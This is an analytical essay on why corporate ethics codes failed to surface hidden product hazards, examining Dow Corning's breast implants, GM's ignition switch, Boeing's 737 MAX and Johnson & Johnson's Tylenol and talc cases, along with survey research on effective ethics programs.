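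In 1988 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put implants in the class of devices for which it could demand evidence of safety. In 1991 its advisory panel concluded that the manufacturers had not supplied enough evidence. That December a jury awarded Mariann Hopkins $7.3 million from Dow Corning. According to a PBS chronology, her lawyer had used memos from the Stern case, and he gave the FDA several internal documents it had never seen.

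On January 6, 1992, the FDA's commissioner called for a moratorium on silicone breast implants. In February, Dow Corning released hundreds of internal documents after the FDA threatened to make them public. It also replaced its chief executive and removed Ludington, the founder of the ethics program, as chairman. The FDA then limited the implants to approved studies, mainly for women who needed reconstruction or a replacement, and Dow Corning left the implant business that year. The FDA lifted the restriction in 2006.

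Dow Corning faced 137 individual lawsuits in December 1991 and 12,359 two years later. In 1993 it and three other companies tentatively agreed to a $4.75 billion settlement, which collapsed because too many women made claims. By May 1995 Dow Corning faced more than 20,000 individual suits and filed for bankruptcy, according to LibreTexts' *Bankruptcy of Dow Corning*. In 1997 it offered $2.4 billion for some 400,000 injury claims, according to Democracy Now! In 1998 it offered $3.2 billion, and 94 percent of the roughly 112,000 claimants who voted accepted.

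### Did the implants make women ill?

Most of the money at stake concerned diseases of the immune system and connective tissue, and the evidence on these came to favor the company. In 1994 researchers at the Mayo Clinic compared 749 women who had implants with 1,498 who did not, and found no association with the connective-tissue diseases they studied. The study was too small to rule out a higher risk of rare diseases. Scleroderma, which hardens the skin and can damage organs, develops in perhaps 2 in 100,000 women a year, so even if implants doubled the risk, a group of 749 would probably have no cases in ten years.

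Larger studies followed with similar results. Implant makers paid for part of this research. Gary Anderson, by then Dow Corning's chief executive, later regretted the funding because it left the company without independent defenders. Judges and public bodies therefore sought their own advice. In *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (Jones, 1996), a federal judge in Oregon considered claims of a syndrome with hundreds of symptoms that are common in the general population. After hearing from impartial scientists, he ruled the evidence of causation scientifically invalid.

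An Alabama judge overseeing the federal implant cases appointed another panel. In December 1998, after two years' work, it reported no proven link between implants and disease. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an independent adviser to the American government, concluded that implants did not cause autoimmune disease. It also reported that they could harden or scar breast tissue and would eventually rupture, so surgeons would have to remove or replace them. Some women still attribute chronic illness to their implants, and the FDA now requires a prominent warning on them.

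The findings undercut the most serious accusation, that Dow Corning knowingly sold a product that gave women systemic disease, but they do not show that the company was open about what it knew. A woman considering cosmetic surgery in 1978 would have wanted to know that implants were rupturing more than expected, even if a rupture meant only another operation. She might also have wanted to know that nobody had checked whether women with implants developed more rheumatic disease.

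### The company's defense and its critics' reply

Dow Corning maintained that its warnings kept pace with the medical literature and that, like most device makers, it relied on surgeons to inform patients. It said surgeons strongly objected to companies contacting patients directly. This defense is partly reasonable, because a surgeon could examine a woman and discuss her particular risks. But the company wrote booklets for patients that reassured them about how long the implants would last, and it could have used those booklets to tell them about ruptures too.

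The company also had a large file of safety research. In Epi Monitor's *Historical Interviews* (1992), Dow Corning's technical director for health care, Robert LeVier, cited 329 laboratory studies and the lack of poisoning elsewhere in the body across several species. But he acknowledged that the company had sponsored no epidemiological study of rheumatic disease until about ten months earlier. Women had been receiving the implants for nearly three decades. His colleague Ralph Cook considered the timing reasonable because the medical literature contained only scattered reports of such illness. That is a fair reason to doubt a link, but a company that waits for more reports before studying a risk should tell its customers that it has not studied that risk.

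At a 1995 trial in Texas, Dow Corning's lawyer argued that jurors could not judge the employees' ethics without considering the science, according to Frontline's *Closing Arguments*. He was right that an employee who reasonably believes a product is harmless is less blameworthy than one who knows it causes disease. The jury nevertheless found that the company had misrepresented the implants, and awarded one woman $5.2 million. The jurors also accepted that the implants had made her ill, a conclusion that later science makes hard to defend.

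The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the company described the released memos as one side of an internal debate. That may well be true, but patients did not know that the company's own staff disagreed, and a booklet that promised a lifetime of use left out the concerns in the memos.

Critics thought Dow Corning was concealing evidence as well as choosing its words carefully. In a letter seeking prosecution, the consumer group Public Citizen alleged that the company had left 29 safety studies out of a 1989 report to the FDA, according to Citeline's *Dow Corning Criminal Prosecution for Withholding Silicone Safety Data*. When the company hired a former attorney general to review its conduct, the Los Angeles Times editorial *Dow* objected that an internal review was no substitute for releasing the documents.

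The argument continued after the scientific evidence shifted in Dow Corning's favor. Marcia Angell, the executive editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, defended the studies in a 1996 book that criticized the lawsuits. Mother Jones' *Implanted Evidence* (1998) called her the "chief apologist for implants" and objected that she treated Dow Corning as nearly innocent. The company could have been right about disease and still have told patients too little, but both sides tended to treat the first question as settling the second.

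### Why the audits missed it

There is no sign that an ethics audit examined the safety of the implants. On a three-year cycle, the auditors should have reached the implant business about five times between 1976 and 1991. In its 1995 statement defending itself, the company cited laboratory studies and package inserts but no audit. An audit that had examined the implants and found nothing wrong would have been useful evidence, so the omission suggests that there was no such audit.

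The small size of the implant business helps explain why senior managers paid little attention to it. Stephanie Burns, who later ran the company, said in SCI's *Leading lady* that implants were never more than 1 percent of revenues. The Los Angeles Times' *Dow Corning* described them as a money loser in a company with $1.8 billion in annual sales. But size doesn't explain why the auditors missed the trouble, since they were supposed to visit every operation. Greed is also a less convincing explanation, because the company could have dropped the product at little cost, at least before the lawsuits multiplied.

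The scope of the audits explains more of the failure. The committee looked for misconduct by people who dealt with customers, officials and distributors, while scientists and product groups were responsible for product safety. An employee worried about ruptures would probably have considered them a technical problem and gone to a colleague in engineering, as Talcott did, rather than raise them at an ethics meeting.

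The way auditors gathered information made this worse. They relied on managers to identify the main ethical issues, and a manager had little reason to volunteer a problem with her own product. If all 35 employees attended a three-hour review, each had about five minutes to speak in front of colleagues once every three years. The salesman who compared a batch of implants to the Pinto put his complaint in writing, but he would have needed unusual courage to repeat it at a review.

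The audits were also poorly timed. The chemist had to give an answer in two hours, but an audit might come two years later, when the product was already on sale. If the auditor then asked whether anything improper had happened, everyone who had approved the product could honestly say no.

The influence of Dow Corning's lawyers may explain why the ethics program failed during the lawsuits of the 1980s and later, but it cannot explain the hurried launch of 1975. Workforce, a trade magazine, argued in 1997 that the company had the right programs in place, including an ethics committee and a code of values, but that its lawyers saw the crisis as a legal matter and drowned out anyone who might have suggested another response. Consistent with this account, courts had kept Talcott's testimony confidential at the request of the company, which said this would protect trade secrets.

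The program's failure is hardest to defend after the Stern verdict in 1984, when a jury awarded $1.5 million in punitive damages after seeing the company's own documents. The conduct committee no longer needed an employee to come forward about the implants. It reported to the board and could have asked to see the same documents. The company expanded its warnings to surgeons the next year but denied that the verdict had forced it to. The narrow scope of the audits and their reliance on managers probably explain the early failure, and legal caution probably helped prolong it. These conclusions rest on the program's design and the company's actions, because the minutes that would settle the question are not public.

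### The ethics officer's wife

Swanson had evidence about the implants from his wife, Colleen, who had received Dow Corning's implants in about 1974, before the hurried launch. She developed severe migraines, joint pain and numbness, which she came to attribute to them. In 1991 surgeons removed the implants, which were leaking. Swanson then told the company he would no longer help defend the product. She settled a lawsuit against Dow Corning in 1993, and he retired the same year, stigmatized at work, according to Publishers Weekly's *Informed Consent*.

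The best-known account of the affair is John Byrne's *Informed Consent* (1995). Byrne, a *Business Week* journalist, relied heavily on the Swansons, who were to receive half the royalties, according to the Kirkus Reviews review (1995). Swanson knew the program better than almost anyone, but he had an ill wife, a broken career and a financial interest in the story. The book came out before the 1998 panel and the Institute of Medicine reported, so its account of Colleen's illness warrants more caution than its account of the company's meetings and memos.

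Even without the book, Swanson's recusal helps explain why the ethics program didn't catch the trouble. Withdrawing was the usual and honorable response to a conflict of interest. But it removed the man who had built the program from the company's most serious ethical problem, and the program had no procedure that obliged anyone else to take it up.

In 2010 the Ethisphere Institute, which rates corporate ethics programs, named Dow Corning one of the World's Most Ethical Companies for business practices and initiatives reflected in its Code of Conduct (CHEManager, *Dow Corning Recognized Among World's Most Ethical Companies*, 2010). The company may have improved a great deal by then. But outsiders had also admired its 1980s ethics program for its committee, audits and access to the board, during the years when the program did not catch the trouble with the implants.

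## What did written principles do at General Motors, Boeing and Johnson and Johnson?

Written principles did little to expose hidden hazards at General Motors or Boeing. Dow Corning's ethics auditors had looked in the wrong places, but engineers and lawyers at General Motors had evidence of a defect, and the company still took more than a decade to recall the cars. The usual counterexample is Johnson & Johnson's 1982 recall of Tylenol, which its managers credited to the company's Credo. However, the poisonings were already national news, and the same Credo applied throughout the company's later dispute over asbestos in its talc.

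### A part below its own specification

The first document that mattered at General Motors (GM) was an engineering specification for the torque, or turning force, needed to move the ignition key in small cars such as the Chevrolet Cobalt. The target was 20 newton-centimeters, with a minimum of 15. In January 2002 the supplier, Delphi, tested the switch, and every set of samples fell short, according to Fortune (2014). The next month a Delphi engineer reported a value as low as 9.5 and warned that a fix could crack parts of the switch or wear it out early.

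Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* quotes Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible for the part, as replying that Delphi should do nothing if more torque would "destroy this switch". He called it "the switch from hell", and it went into production with his approval.

A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could now turn the key to the accessory position while the car was moving. When that happened, the engine stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags stopped working.

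In March 2014 GM asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team held more than 350 interviews and reviewed 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. Valukas concluded that DeGiorgio knew the switch was below specification, and found no evidence that anyone else knew at the time (Automotive News Europe, 2014). DeGiorgio said he had not realized it was a safety risk. When another engineer asked him in 2004 whether the switch met its torque specification, he started two emails but sent neither.

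### Why a stall counted as an inconvenience

Many other people knew that the cars stalled. Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told senators that GM's engineers were fully aware of the stalls but did not consider them a safety issue. The engineers investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to the accessory position also disabled the airbags. They saw the stalls as a "customer convenience" issue, according to the report (quoted in GM Authority, 2014).

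This classification determined how the engineers treated cost. According to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling*, Valukas found that employees had received two conflicting messages: "when safety is at issue, cost is irrelevant" and "cost is everything". The first is a strong safety principle, but it applied only once someone had decided that safety was at issue. The engineers hadn't decided that, so they could debate whether each fix was worth its price without breaking the principle.

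In February 2005 GM sent its dealers, but not its customers, a preliminary notice about the switch. The notice warned of stalls and asked dealers to tell customers to take unessential items off their key chains. The next day, according to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), a review committee received a presentation with two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch.

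In December 2005, GM sent a fuller bulletin to dealers and to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The draft had said that the cars could stall, but GM's product investigators removed the word. The quality manager who wrote the draft explained that "stall" was a "hot" word because it might suggest that GM should recall the cars. The final text mentioned low torque and said that a driver might inadvertently turn off the ignition, which was accurate but would have alarmed few readers. The edit complicates the claim that GM simply failed to see a safety problem, since some of its employees knew how the regulator might see one.

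### Committees, missing notes and banned words

Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes Valukas's finding that the switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees". He could not identify who had made the decisions. His report, as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2014), adds that it was often hard to tell who sat on the committees or what they considered, because they rarely kept minutes.

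The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes two habits that employees had named. In the "GM nod", everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan and then does nothing. In the "GM salute", people cross their arms and point at others. Some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want them to. An ethics officer investigating the choices of 2005 would have found that committees were involved and that no one person had refused to fix the switch.

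In January 2008 GM trained engineers on the causes of recalls and how to write about them. The training slides appear in NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), the regulator's settlement with GM, and list nearly 70 words and phrases to avoid. Some are lurid, such as "widow-maker" and "rolling sarcophagus", but the list also includes "safety", "serious", "failure" and "defect". Engineers were supposed to replace "problem" with "issue, condition, matter", and "defect" with "does not perform to design".

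Some of this advice was sensible. "Visible crack 25mm long" is more informative than "failed", and the slides also included an instruction to make sure someone addressed each product risk. But the substitutes for "defect" and "safety" removed information. Under federal law, a manufacturer that decides a defect is related to safety must notify the regulator within five working days. Engineers who avoid both words make it easier for their company to put off that decision. According to the slides, 34 percent of the safety comments from drivers of company cars contained inappropriate language, such as "Dangerous... almost caused accident".

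The presentation can't explain the decisions of 2002 to 2007, because it came later. But the deletion of "stall" in 2005 suggests that the habit already existed.

### Eleven years to a recall

In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but left the part number unchanged. Investigators later noticed that accident data for the Cobalt differed markedly before and after the 2008 model year. They couldn't explain the difference because GM's records showed no change to the switch.

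GM staff began to notice in 2007 that airbags in Cobalts were failing to open. GM had a copy of a police report from that year that suggested a connection with the ignition, but the lawyers and engineers working on airbag cases did not learn of it until 2014. By 2011 GM's outside lawyers were warning of punitive damages. DeGiorgio delayed the investigation further by telling GM's safety engineers that he had never changed the switch. GM finally understood the problem in 2013, after an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took the switches apart and compared them. It then took 10 months to begin the recall.

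The recall covered 2,190,934 cars in the United States and about 2.6 million in all. At the time, GM linked the defect to at least 13 deaths, according to the Washington Examiner's *Highlights from General Motors investigation*. A GM-funded compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

The two counts used different standards. GM's count covered frontal crashes in which the airbags had not opened. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the fund, explained his rules at the Senate Commerce Committee hearing *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015). He asked only whether the switch was the proximate cause of the accident, and ignored whether the driver had been speeding, drinking or texting. Families of pedestrians and of people in other cars could also claim.

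GM admitted that it had notified the regulator too late and paid a $35 million penalty, the legal maximum, or about $16 for each recalled American car. Without that cap, the penalty of up to $7,000 per vehicle could have exceeded $15 billion in total. In 2015 GM also paid $900 million to settle a federal criminal case.

### How far up did the knowledge go?

General Motors said the Valukas report had revealed no conspiracy to cover up the facts and no evidence that any employee had traded safety for lower costs. Fifteen employees left the company, and GM disciplined five more. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told Valukas that his report "amounts to a corporate defense against criminal charges". It said he had left out material showing that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. The group also objected, in *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*,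 that he never established who had put the less safe of two switch designs into production. GM had had the safer design since 2001 but did not adopt it until 2006.

There is little evidence of what GM's top executives knew. ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* reports that Rick Wagoner, then chief executive, "may have viewed" a 2009 presentation with a backup slide on the Cobalt's key. The slide described a change to the key as a way to cut warranty costs. That part of the presentation did not mention the airbags or any deaths.

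GM commissioned the report, which is a reason to be cautious about its findings on top management. Its findings about the committees and the deleted word are more credible because they embarrass GM and are supported by many documents. The disagreement also affects what a better code could have done. Valukas's account implies that the engineers needed to know how the airbags worked more than they needed ethics training. If his critics are right that senior people understood the danger, the company needed someone able to enforce its rules against them.

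### Speak Up for Safety

General Motors' *GM Safety Initiatives Listed* (2014) announced a vice president for global vehicle safety, 35 more product investigators and a program called Speak Up for Safety, which encouraged employees to report possible hazards. GM issued a non-retaliation policy that October. Its online code, *We Put Safety First*, now tells employees to report safety issues right away "even if doing so could delay a project".

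Lean Blog's *GM's Speak Up for Safety Program* (2014) called the program a solution to the wrong problem. An engineer had flagged the switch in 2001 and a service technician in 2003, so the failure lay with the leaders who hadn't listened. That criticism is fair of a hotline alone, but GM also added investigators, so there were more people to listen.

The program has had at least one success. In 2013, a student named Sulimirski noticed that his father's car stalled at highway speeds and smelled of gasoline, but he didn't know whom to tell at GM. When he returned to GM as a trainee in 2014, he reported the problem through the new program, and GM recalled more than 10,000 older Cadillacs as a result, according to Georgia Tech's *Report from co-op student helps spur GM safety recall* (2014).

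Broader evidence is harder to interpret. Autoblog (2019) reported that GM's recalls had been falling in recent years, but experts thought it too soon to draw conclusions. Fewer recalls could mean safer cars or less willingness to admit defects. In 2014 the senator who chaired the hearing had called GM's record number of recalls "a good sign". GM treats the number of employee submissions as a measure of engagement, but that number measures how many concerns employees raise, not how many hazards the company fixes.

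For at least a year, GM had to give the regulator, NHTSA, a monthly list of every safety issue it was considering in cars already on the road. It also had to stop postponing recall meetings merely because it had not yet found the exact cause or a remedy. These rules limited how long a concern could stay within the company, but they took effect at about the same time as Speak Up for Safety, so any improvement in GM's conduct could have come from either.

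### What Boeing told its regulator

While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, its code of conduct required employees to obey the law and promptly report illegal or unethical conduct. The MAX was a new version of an old airliner, and its engines were larger and mounted farther forward. In some maneuvers they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor.

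A group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided how much training pilots of older 737s would need. Boeing wanted a short computer course because simulator sessions would cost its customers money. It had described MCAS to the group as software for rare, high-speed maneuvers, but its engineers later extended MCAS to low speeds, including during takeoff and landing. Two of Boeing's technical pilots learned of the change in November 2016 and did not tell the group. The FAA's training report and the manuals that American airlines gave their pilots then left out MCAS.

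Boeing admitted this in the statement of facts attached to its 2021 settlement. Other Boeing employees had described the extended software to different FAA officials, who judged whether the aircraft was airworthy. But the officials deciding what pilots needed to know did not receive that information, much as Ford's recall office did not receive the company's crash test results.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading led MCAS to push the nose of a Lion Air flight down repeatedly. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on March 10, 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

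### A compliance program on prosecutors' terms

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The same day, Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop a charge after a set period if a company keeps its promises. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines. It also had to design, implement and enforce a compliance and ethics program to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations, and report on the program to prosecutors.

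The agreement did not require an independent monitor. Prosecutors said at the time that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it.

On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May, the U.S. Department of Justice found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce the program (*United States v. The Boeing Company*). Boeing maintained that it had honored the terms. No court reviewed the finding, because Boeing had agreed to let the government decide whether it had breached the agreement.

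Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but in December 2024 the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal, partly because it let Boeing veto the government's choice of monitor. In May 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the case. TribLive reports that the terms were $444.5 million more for the victims' families, a new fine of $243.6 million, and over $455 million for improvements, including to the compliance program. Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant and would have no monitor.

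O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025, because he had no authority to refuse. He wrote in the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025) that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". Because Boeing had signed a confession, he also rejected the government's worry that the company might win at trial. A jury had acquitted one of the technical pilots, but he had argued that Boeing made him a scapegoat for a wider failure of its culture.

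Some victims' families appealed, though others had supported the deal. An appeals court rejected the challenge in March 2026 and refused a rehearing in May.

### Did the imposed program change conduct?

According to the government, Boeing did not properly carry out the program in the first three years. The case is therefore better evidence about whether prosecutors can get a company to build a program than about what such a program achieves. Boeing had strong reasons to comply, including an open criminal charge and intense public attention, but prosecutors still found its effort inadequate.

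The program was also narrow because it targeted fraud. It might have caught a technical pilot misleading the FAA. It was not designed to check whether a single sensor should control the nose of an airliner, or whether workers had bolted a panel in place, so a company could run an excellent anti-fraud program and still build a dangerous aircraft.

In 2025 the Justice Department said Boeing had made "meaningful progress" on compliance. O'Connor was unconvinced, and with reason, since the department had argued the year before that Boeing could not fix its culture without a monitor. The department may have seen real improvement since then, but it was also defending a settlement.

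GM's 2015 agreement, by contrast, required an independent monitor, and prosecutors dropped the case three years later without finding a breach. The monitor may explain the different outcome, but the companies also had different products, managers and prosecutors, and two cases are too few to tell which of these differences mattered.

### Tylenol in 1982

Robert Wood Johnson, who ran Johnson & Johnson, wrote its Credo in 1943. The one-page document puts the company's responsibility to patients, doctors and others who use its products first, and its responsibility to stockholders last. It does not say who must report a hazard, to whom, or how quickly. In the 1970s James Burke, later the chairman, held meetings at which managers debated whether the company should live by the document or take it off the wall.

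In late September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. Investigators connected the deaths to Tylenol within days. Johnson and Johnson warned the public, stopped advertising and withdrew the affected batches. After a report of another poisoning in California, it recalled about 31 million bottles nationwide, which cost more than $100 million. Tylenol returned in tamper-resistant packaging before the end of the year and regained most of its market share. Burke said the Credo had guided the decisions.

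### Talc and asbestos

Asbestos, which causes cancer, can occur in the same rock as talc, so mined talc can be contaminated. In 2018 Reuters reported that some tests between 1971 and the early 2000s had found small amounts of asbestos in Johnson & Johnson's talc or powder, and that the company had not disclosed those results to regulators. Most tests had found none. The company rejected the report and said thousands of tests had shown its powder was free of asbestos.

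Johnson & Johnson (2026) still says its talc "is safe, does not contain asbestos and does not cause cancer". It stopped selling talc-based baby powder in the United States in 2020 and worldwide in 2023, and calls the worldwide withdrawal a commercial decision.

Juries have disagreed about the talc. A California jury awarded $966 million to one woman's family in October 2025, according to *Johnson & Johnson to pay $5.5 billion to settle talc-related cancer claims* (Roeder, Muller and Langreth). That December, a Minnesota jury awarded $65.5 million in a case where the plaintiff's lawyers argued that the company knew its talc could contain asbestos (Fortune, 2025). The company said it would appeal. It won a separate trial in Los Angeles in June 2026, where decades-old internal company material did not persuade one of the jurors, according to Top Class Actions (2026).

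The Nation Thailand's *J&J proposes US$5.5bn settlement for ovarian talc claims* reports that on July 22, 2026, a federal magistrate judge ordered the remaining plaintiffs to explain by November 19 why she should not dismiss about 69,000 claims. The issue was specific causation, meaning whether talc had caused each woman's cancer, rather than whether talc can cause the disease at all.

Five days later the company announced a $5.5 billion settlement of about 76,000 ovarian cancer claims, an average of roughly $72,000 each. The deal takes effect only if plaintiffs enroll at least 95 percent of the remaining claims. Insurance Journal's *Johnson & Johnson Announces $5.5 Billion Settlement of Talc Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the deal excludes future lawsuits and that a lawyer for the plaintiffs thinks the total could reach $7 billion or more. The company had earlier tried three times to settle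 through a subsidiary's bankruptcy, but courts dismissed all three cases.

The settlement does not establish whether the powder contained asbestos or what the company knew. As with Dow Corning's implants, the company could be right that its product did not cause disease and still have told its customers too little.

### The Credo or the headlines?

Johnson & Johnson's credo applied during both the Tylenol poisonings and the talc dispute, so it cannot by itself explain why the company acted so differently in them. The talc hazard was much easier to stay silent about. In the Tylenol case, the cyanide was unmistakable, the victims were identified, and a stranger had put the poison there, so a recall did not mean admitting that the company had made a bad product. Customers were also already throwing their capsules away. With talc, the test results conflicted, any cancer would appear decades later,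 and a warning would have implicated the company's own product.

The Credo may still have mattered in 1982. Burke could have limited the recall to Chicago, as some officials preferred, and managers who had recently argued over the document may have agreed more quickly to spend $100 million. But Bristol-Myers, which did not have the Credo, also recalled Excedrin capsules nationwide in 1986 after cyanide in them killed two people near Seattle. It had Johnson & Johnson's success to copy, so the comparison does not show whether the Credo made a difference.

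A better test came in 2009, when a hidden defect came up at the unit that made Tylenol. Some packets of Motrin, a painkiller, contained tablets that might not dissolve properly. A congressional committee later revealed that a contractor for the unit had sent people into stores to buy up the packets, with instructions not to mention a recall. The health risk was small, but few customers knew about the defect, and this time the company did not begin with a public warning. Together, the three episodes suggest that public attention did more than the Credo to produce the company's openness in 1982.

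### What chosen cases can show

These companies appear in books and lawsuits because something went badly wrong or, with Tylenol, unusually well. Cases chosen because they failed cannot show how often companies with codes fail. Suppose 200 companies with codes each discover a hidden hazard, 180 fix it promptly, and five of the other 20 end up in court. A researcher who studies only those five will find a code and a failure in every case, although the failure rate is 10 percent. The five cases could look the same if 100 of the companies had failed. There are also few public records of companies that fixed a hazard early, and none of companies that hid one successfully.

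Investigators also read the files already knowing the outcome. The stall reports stand out now, but in 2005 they were among a great many complaints about GM's cars, and most complaints do not lead to deaths. A fairer sample would include every recall in a given year, each traced back to the first internal report, though it would still miss hazards that never led to a recall.

Cases can still show how a failure happened, and one failure disproves the claim that a written principle is enough. The table compares the three companies on that basis.

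| | General Motors | Boeing | Johnson & Johnson |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the document required | Cost is irrelevant when safety is at issue | Obey the law and report misconduct; from 2021, run an anti-fraud program | Put the people who use the products first |
| Who knew, and when | One engineer knew of the low torque in 2002; many knew of the stalls by 2005 | Two technical pilots learned of the wider use of MCAS in 2016 | Tylenol: the public, within days. Talc: staff saw some positive tests from the 1970s, according to Reuters; the company denies any asbestos |
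| Where the information stopped | With that engineer, and in committees that saw an inconvenience | Before the FAA group that set pilot training | Tylenol: nowhere. Talc: inside the company, according to its critics |
| What changed afterward | Recall in 2014, more investigators, a reporting program and closer federal oversight | A program that prosecutors found inadequate in 2024; dismissal of the charge in 2025 | Tamper-resistant packaging; an end to talc-based baby powder; a proposed $5.5 billion settlement |

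## Which conditions make a code more likely to hold?

The strongest evidence is for outside checks by people who do not depend on the company for business. Codes are also associated with better conduct where managers visibly follow them and where employees use the hotline, but this evidence comes from surveys and company records, which can't rule out other explanations. Laws that require companies to report defects target hidden product risks most directly, but researchers know the least about their effect.

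### Managers who use the code

In his 2009 paper, Kaptein proposed five factors besides a code's existence and tested them. He sent questionnaires to 3,075 Americans who worked for organizations with more than 200 employees, and 2,390 replied. They reported how often in the past year they had seen colleagues do things like make false promises to customers or offer improper gifts. They also described the code, the company's communication about it, and whether their managers set reasonable goals, welcomed bad news and refused to authorize misconduct to meet a target.

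Kaptein added the factors to his analysis one at a time and recorded how much more of the variation in misconduct each one explained.

| Factor, in the order added | Additional variation explained (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The company has a code | 1.9 |
| How often it communicates about the code | 2.7 |
| How clear, accessible and useful that communication is | 10.9 |
| How many issues the code covers | 1.7 |
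| How senior and local managers treat the code | 13.2 |

These numbers depend on the order in which Kaptein entered the variables. The number of issues would have added 10.5 points if it had come straight after the code's existence. The managers' share is large even though it came last. Among employees who gave low ratings to both senior and local managers, nothing else about the code made a significant difference, though effects are also harder to detect in a smaller group. Local managers mattered more than senior ones.

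Once the analysis included the managers, having a code and communicating about it often went with slightly more misconduct. In *Toward Effective Codes*, Kaptein (2011) concluded that codes can even become counter-effective, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The 2009 paper describes leaving out people without a code when measuring the other factors, but its regressions cover nearly 2,200 people, and only about 1,700 respondents knew of a code at their company. It is therefore unclear which groups the final analysis compares. A code may also simply make employees quicker to notice misconduct.

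The larger weakness, which Kaptein's survey shares with earlier ones, is that the same person rated both the managers and the misconduct. Kaptein also dropped five kinds of misconduct because people's answers about them varied too little, which tends to remove rare offenses. Concealing a dangerous defect is rare, so the survey provides better evidence about gifts and false promises than about overheating batteries. Its most useful detail for product safety is the question about bad news, since a test engineer usually takes a worrying result to her supervisor first.

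### Rules inside daily decisions

A company under pressure from prosecutors or the press can show them a booklet or a training course. Weaver, Treviño and Cochran (1999), in *Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance*, surveyed executives at large American companies to find out what leads companies to adopt such programs. Outside pressure encouraged practices that a company can easily decouple from its ordinary work. Top managers' commitment encouraged both these and practices integrated into that work, such as judging employees partly on their ethics. According to Kaptein, the same research found that frequent communication about ethics was the easiest activity to decouple.

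At the infusion-pump company, a decoupled safety rule would be a slide in the annual course. An integrated rule would require a safety engineer who has seen the temperature tests to sign each batch's release form before the shipping department could send out the pumps. The survey measured what companies adopted rather than how their employees behaved afterward, so it doesn't show that such a rule prevents harm.

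*Managing Ethics and Legal Compliance* (Treviño, Weaver, Gibson and Toffler, 1999) reports a survey of more than 10,000 employees at six large American companies, who were asked what they thought their company's ethics program was for. A values-based program appeals to standards that employees share and helps them act on those standards. A compliance-based program concentrates on preventing, detecting and punishing violations. Employees who saw their program as values-based reported the best results, including less misconduct and more willingness to report violations and bring managers bad news. Those who saw it as compliance-based also reported better results, but the association was weaker. Employees who thought the program existed to protect top management from blame reported worse results.

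Employees could see one program as serving several of these purposes, so the survey doesn't show that companies should drop rules or discipline. Schell-Busey's pooled result for enforcement, though small, also supports keeping them. Values should help most with a hazard that no rule mentions, because an employee who cares only about compliance may stop looking once she finds no violation. But a rule can tell her whom to call about three hot batteries, which "put patients first" doesn't. As in Kaptein's survey, the same employees described both the program and its results, and those in this survey worked at only six companies.

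### Pay and promotion

A bonus can undo a code because employees learn from it what the company will pay for. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma tested part of this idea in a 2004 laboratory experiment in which participants made words from sets of letters and then checked their own work. Participants with a specific target overstated their results more often than those told only to do their best, especially when they had narrowly missed the target. This held whether or not they were paid for reaching it.

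Wells Fargo, an American bank, set aggressive sales targets for its branch employees, and thousands of them opened accounts that customers had not requested. The bank's rules forbade this, and it fired about 5,300 people over five years, but it kept the targets for most of that time. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018) reports that officers did not follow up on numerous hotline reports from employees about the accounts.

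The same conflict can arise in product development, where a manager's bonus may depend on a launch date. Bonuses for safety are hard to design, because a bonus for having few recalls would reward silence, while one for reporting defects could bring in many trivial reports. A company could instead make sure that an engineer who delays a launch in good faith doesn't lose a promotion over it. The word game and the Wells Fargo affair don't show whether that would work. They show that targets tempt people to misstate facts they already know, but employees may not yet know about a hazard.

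### Hotlines that employees use

A reporting channel lets an employee go around a supervisor who is part of the problem and gives senior managers a chance to act before the matter reaches court. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 American public companies, using data from NAVEX, the largest seller of these systems.

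Companies with more internal reports had less legal trouble later. The two researchers summarized figures from an earlier version of their article in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). Companies whose reporting systems were one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) more active had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements. The published article also found fewer and smaller government fines.

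These are outcomes rather than opinions, but the companies with active hotlines already tended to be older, more profitable and better governed. A well-run company may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, even if the reports change nothing. Still, the result is evidence against the view, which some executives seem to hold, that a busy hotline is a bad sign. NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* describes leadership teams that aimed for zero reports, a goal they could easily reach by not telling anyone about the hotline.

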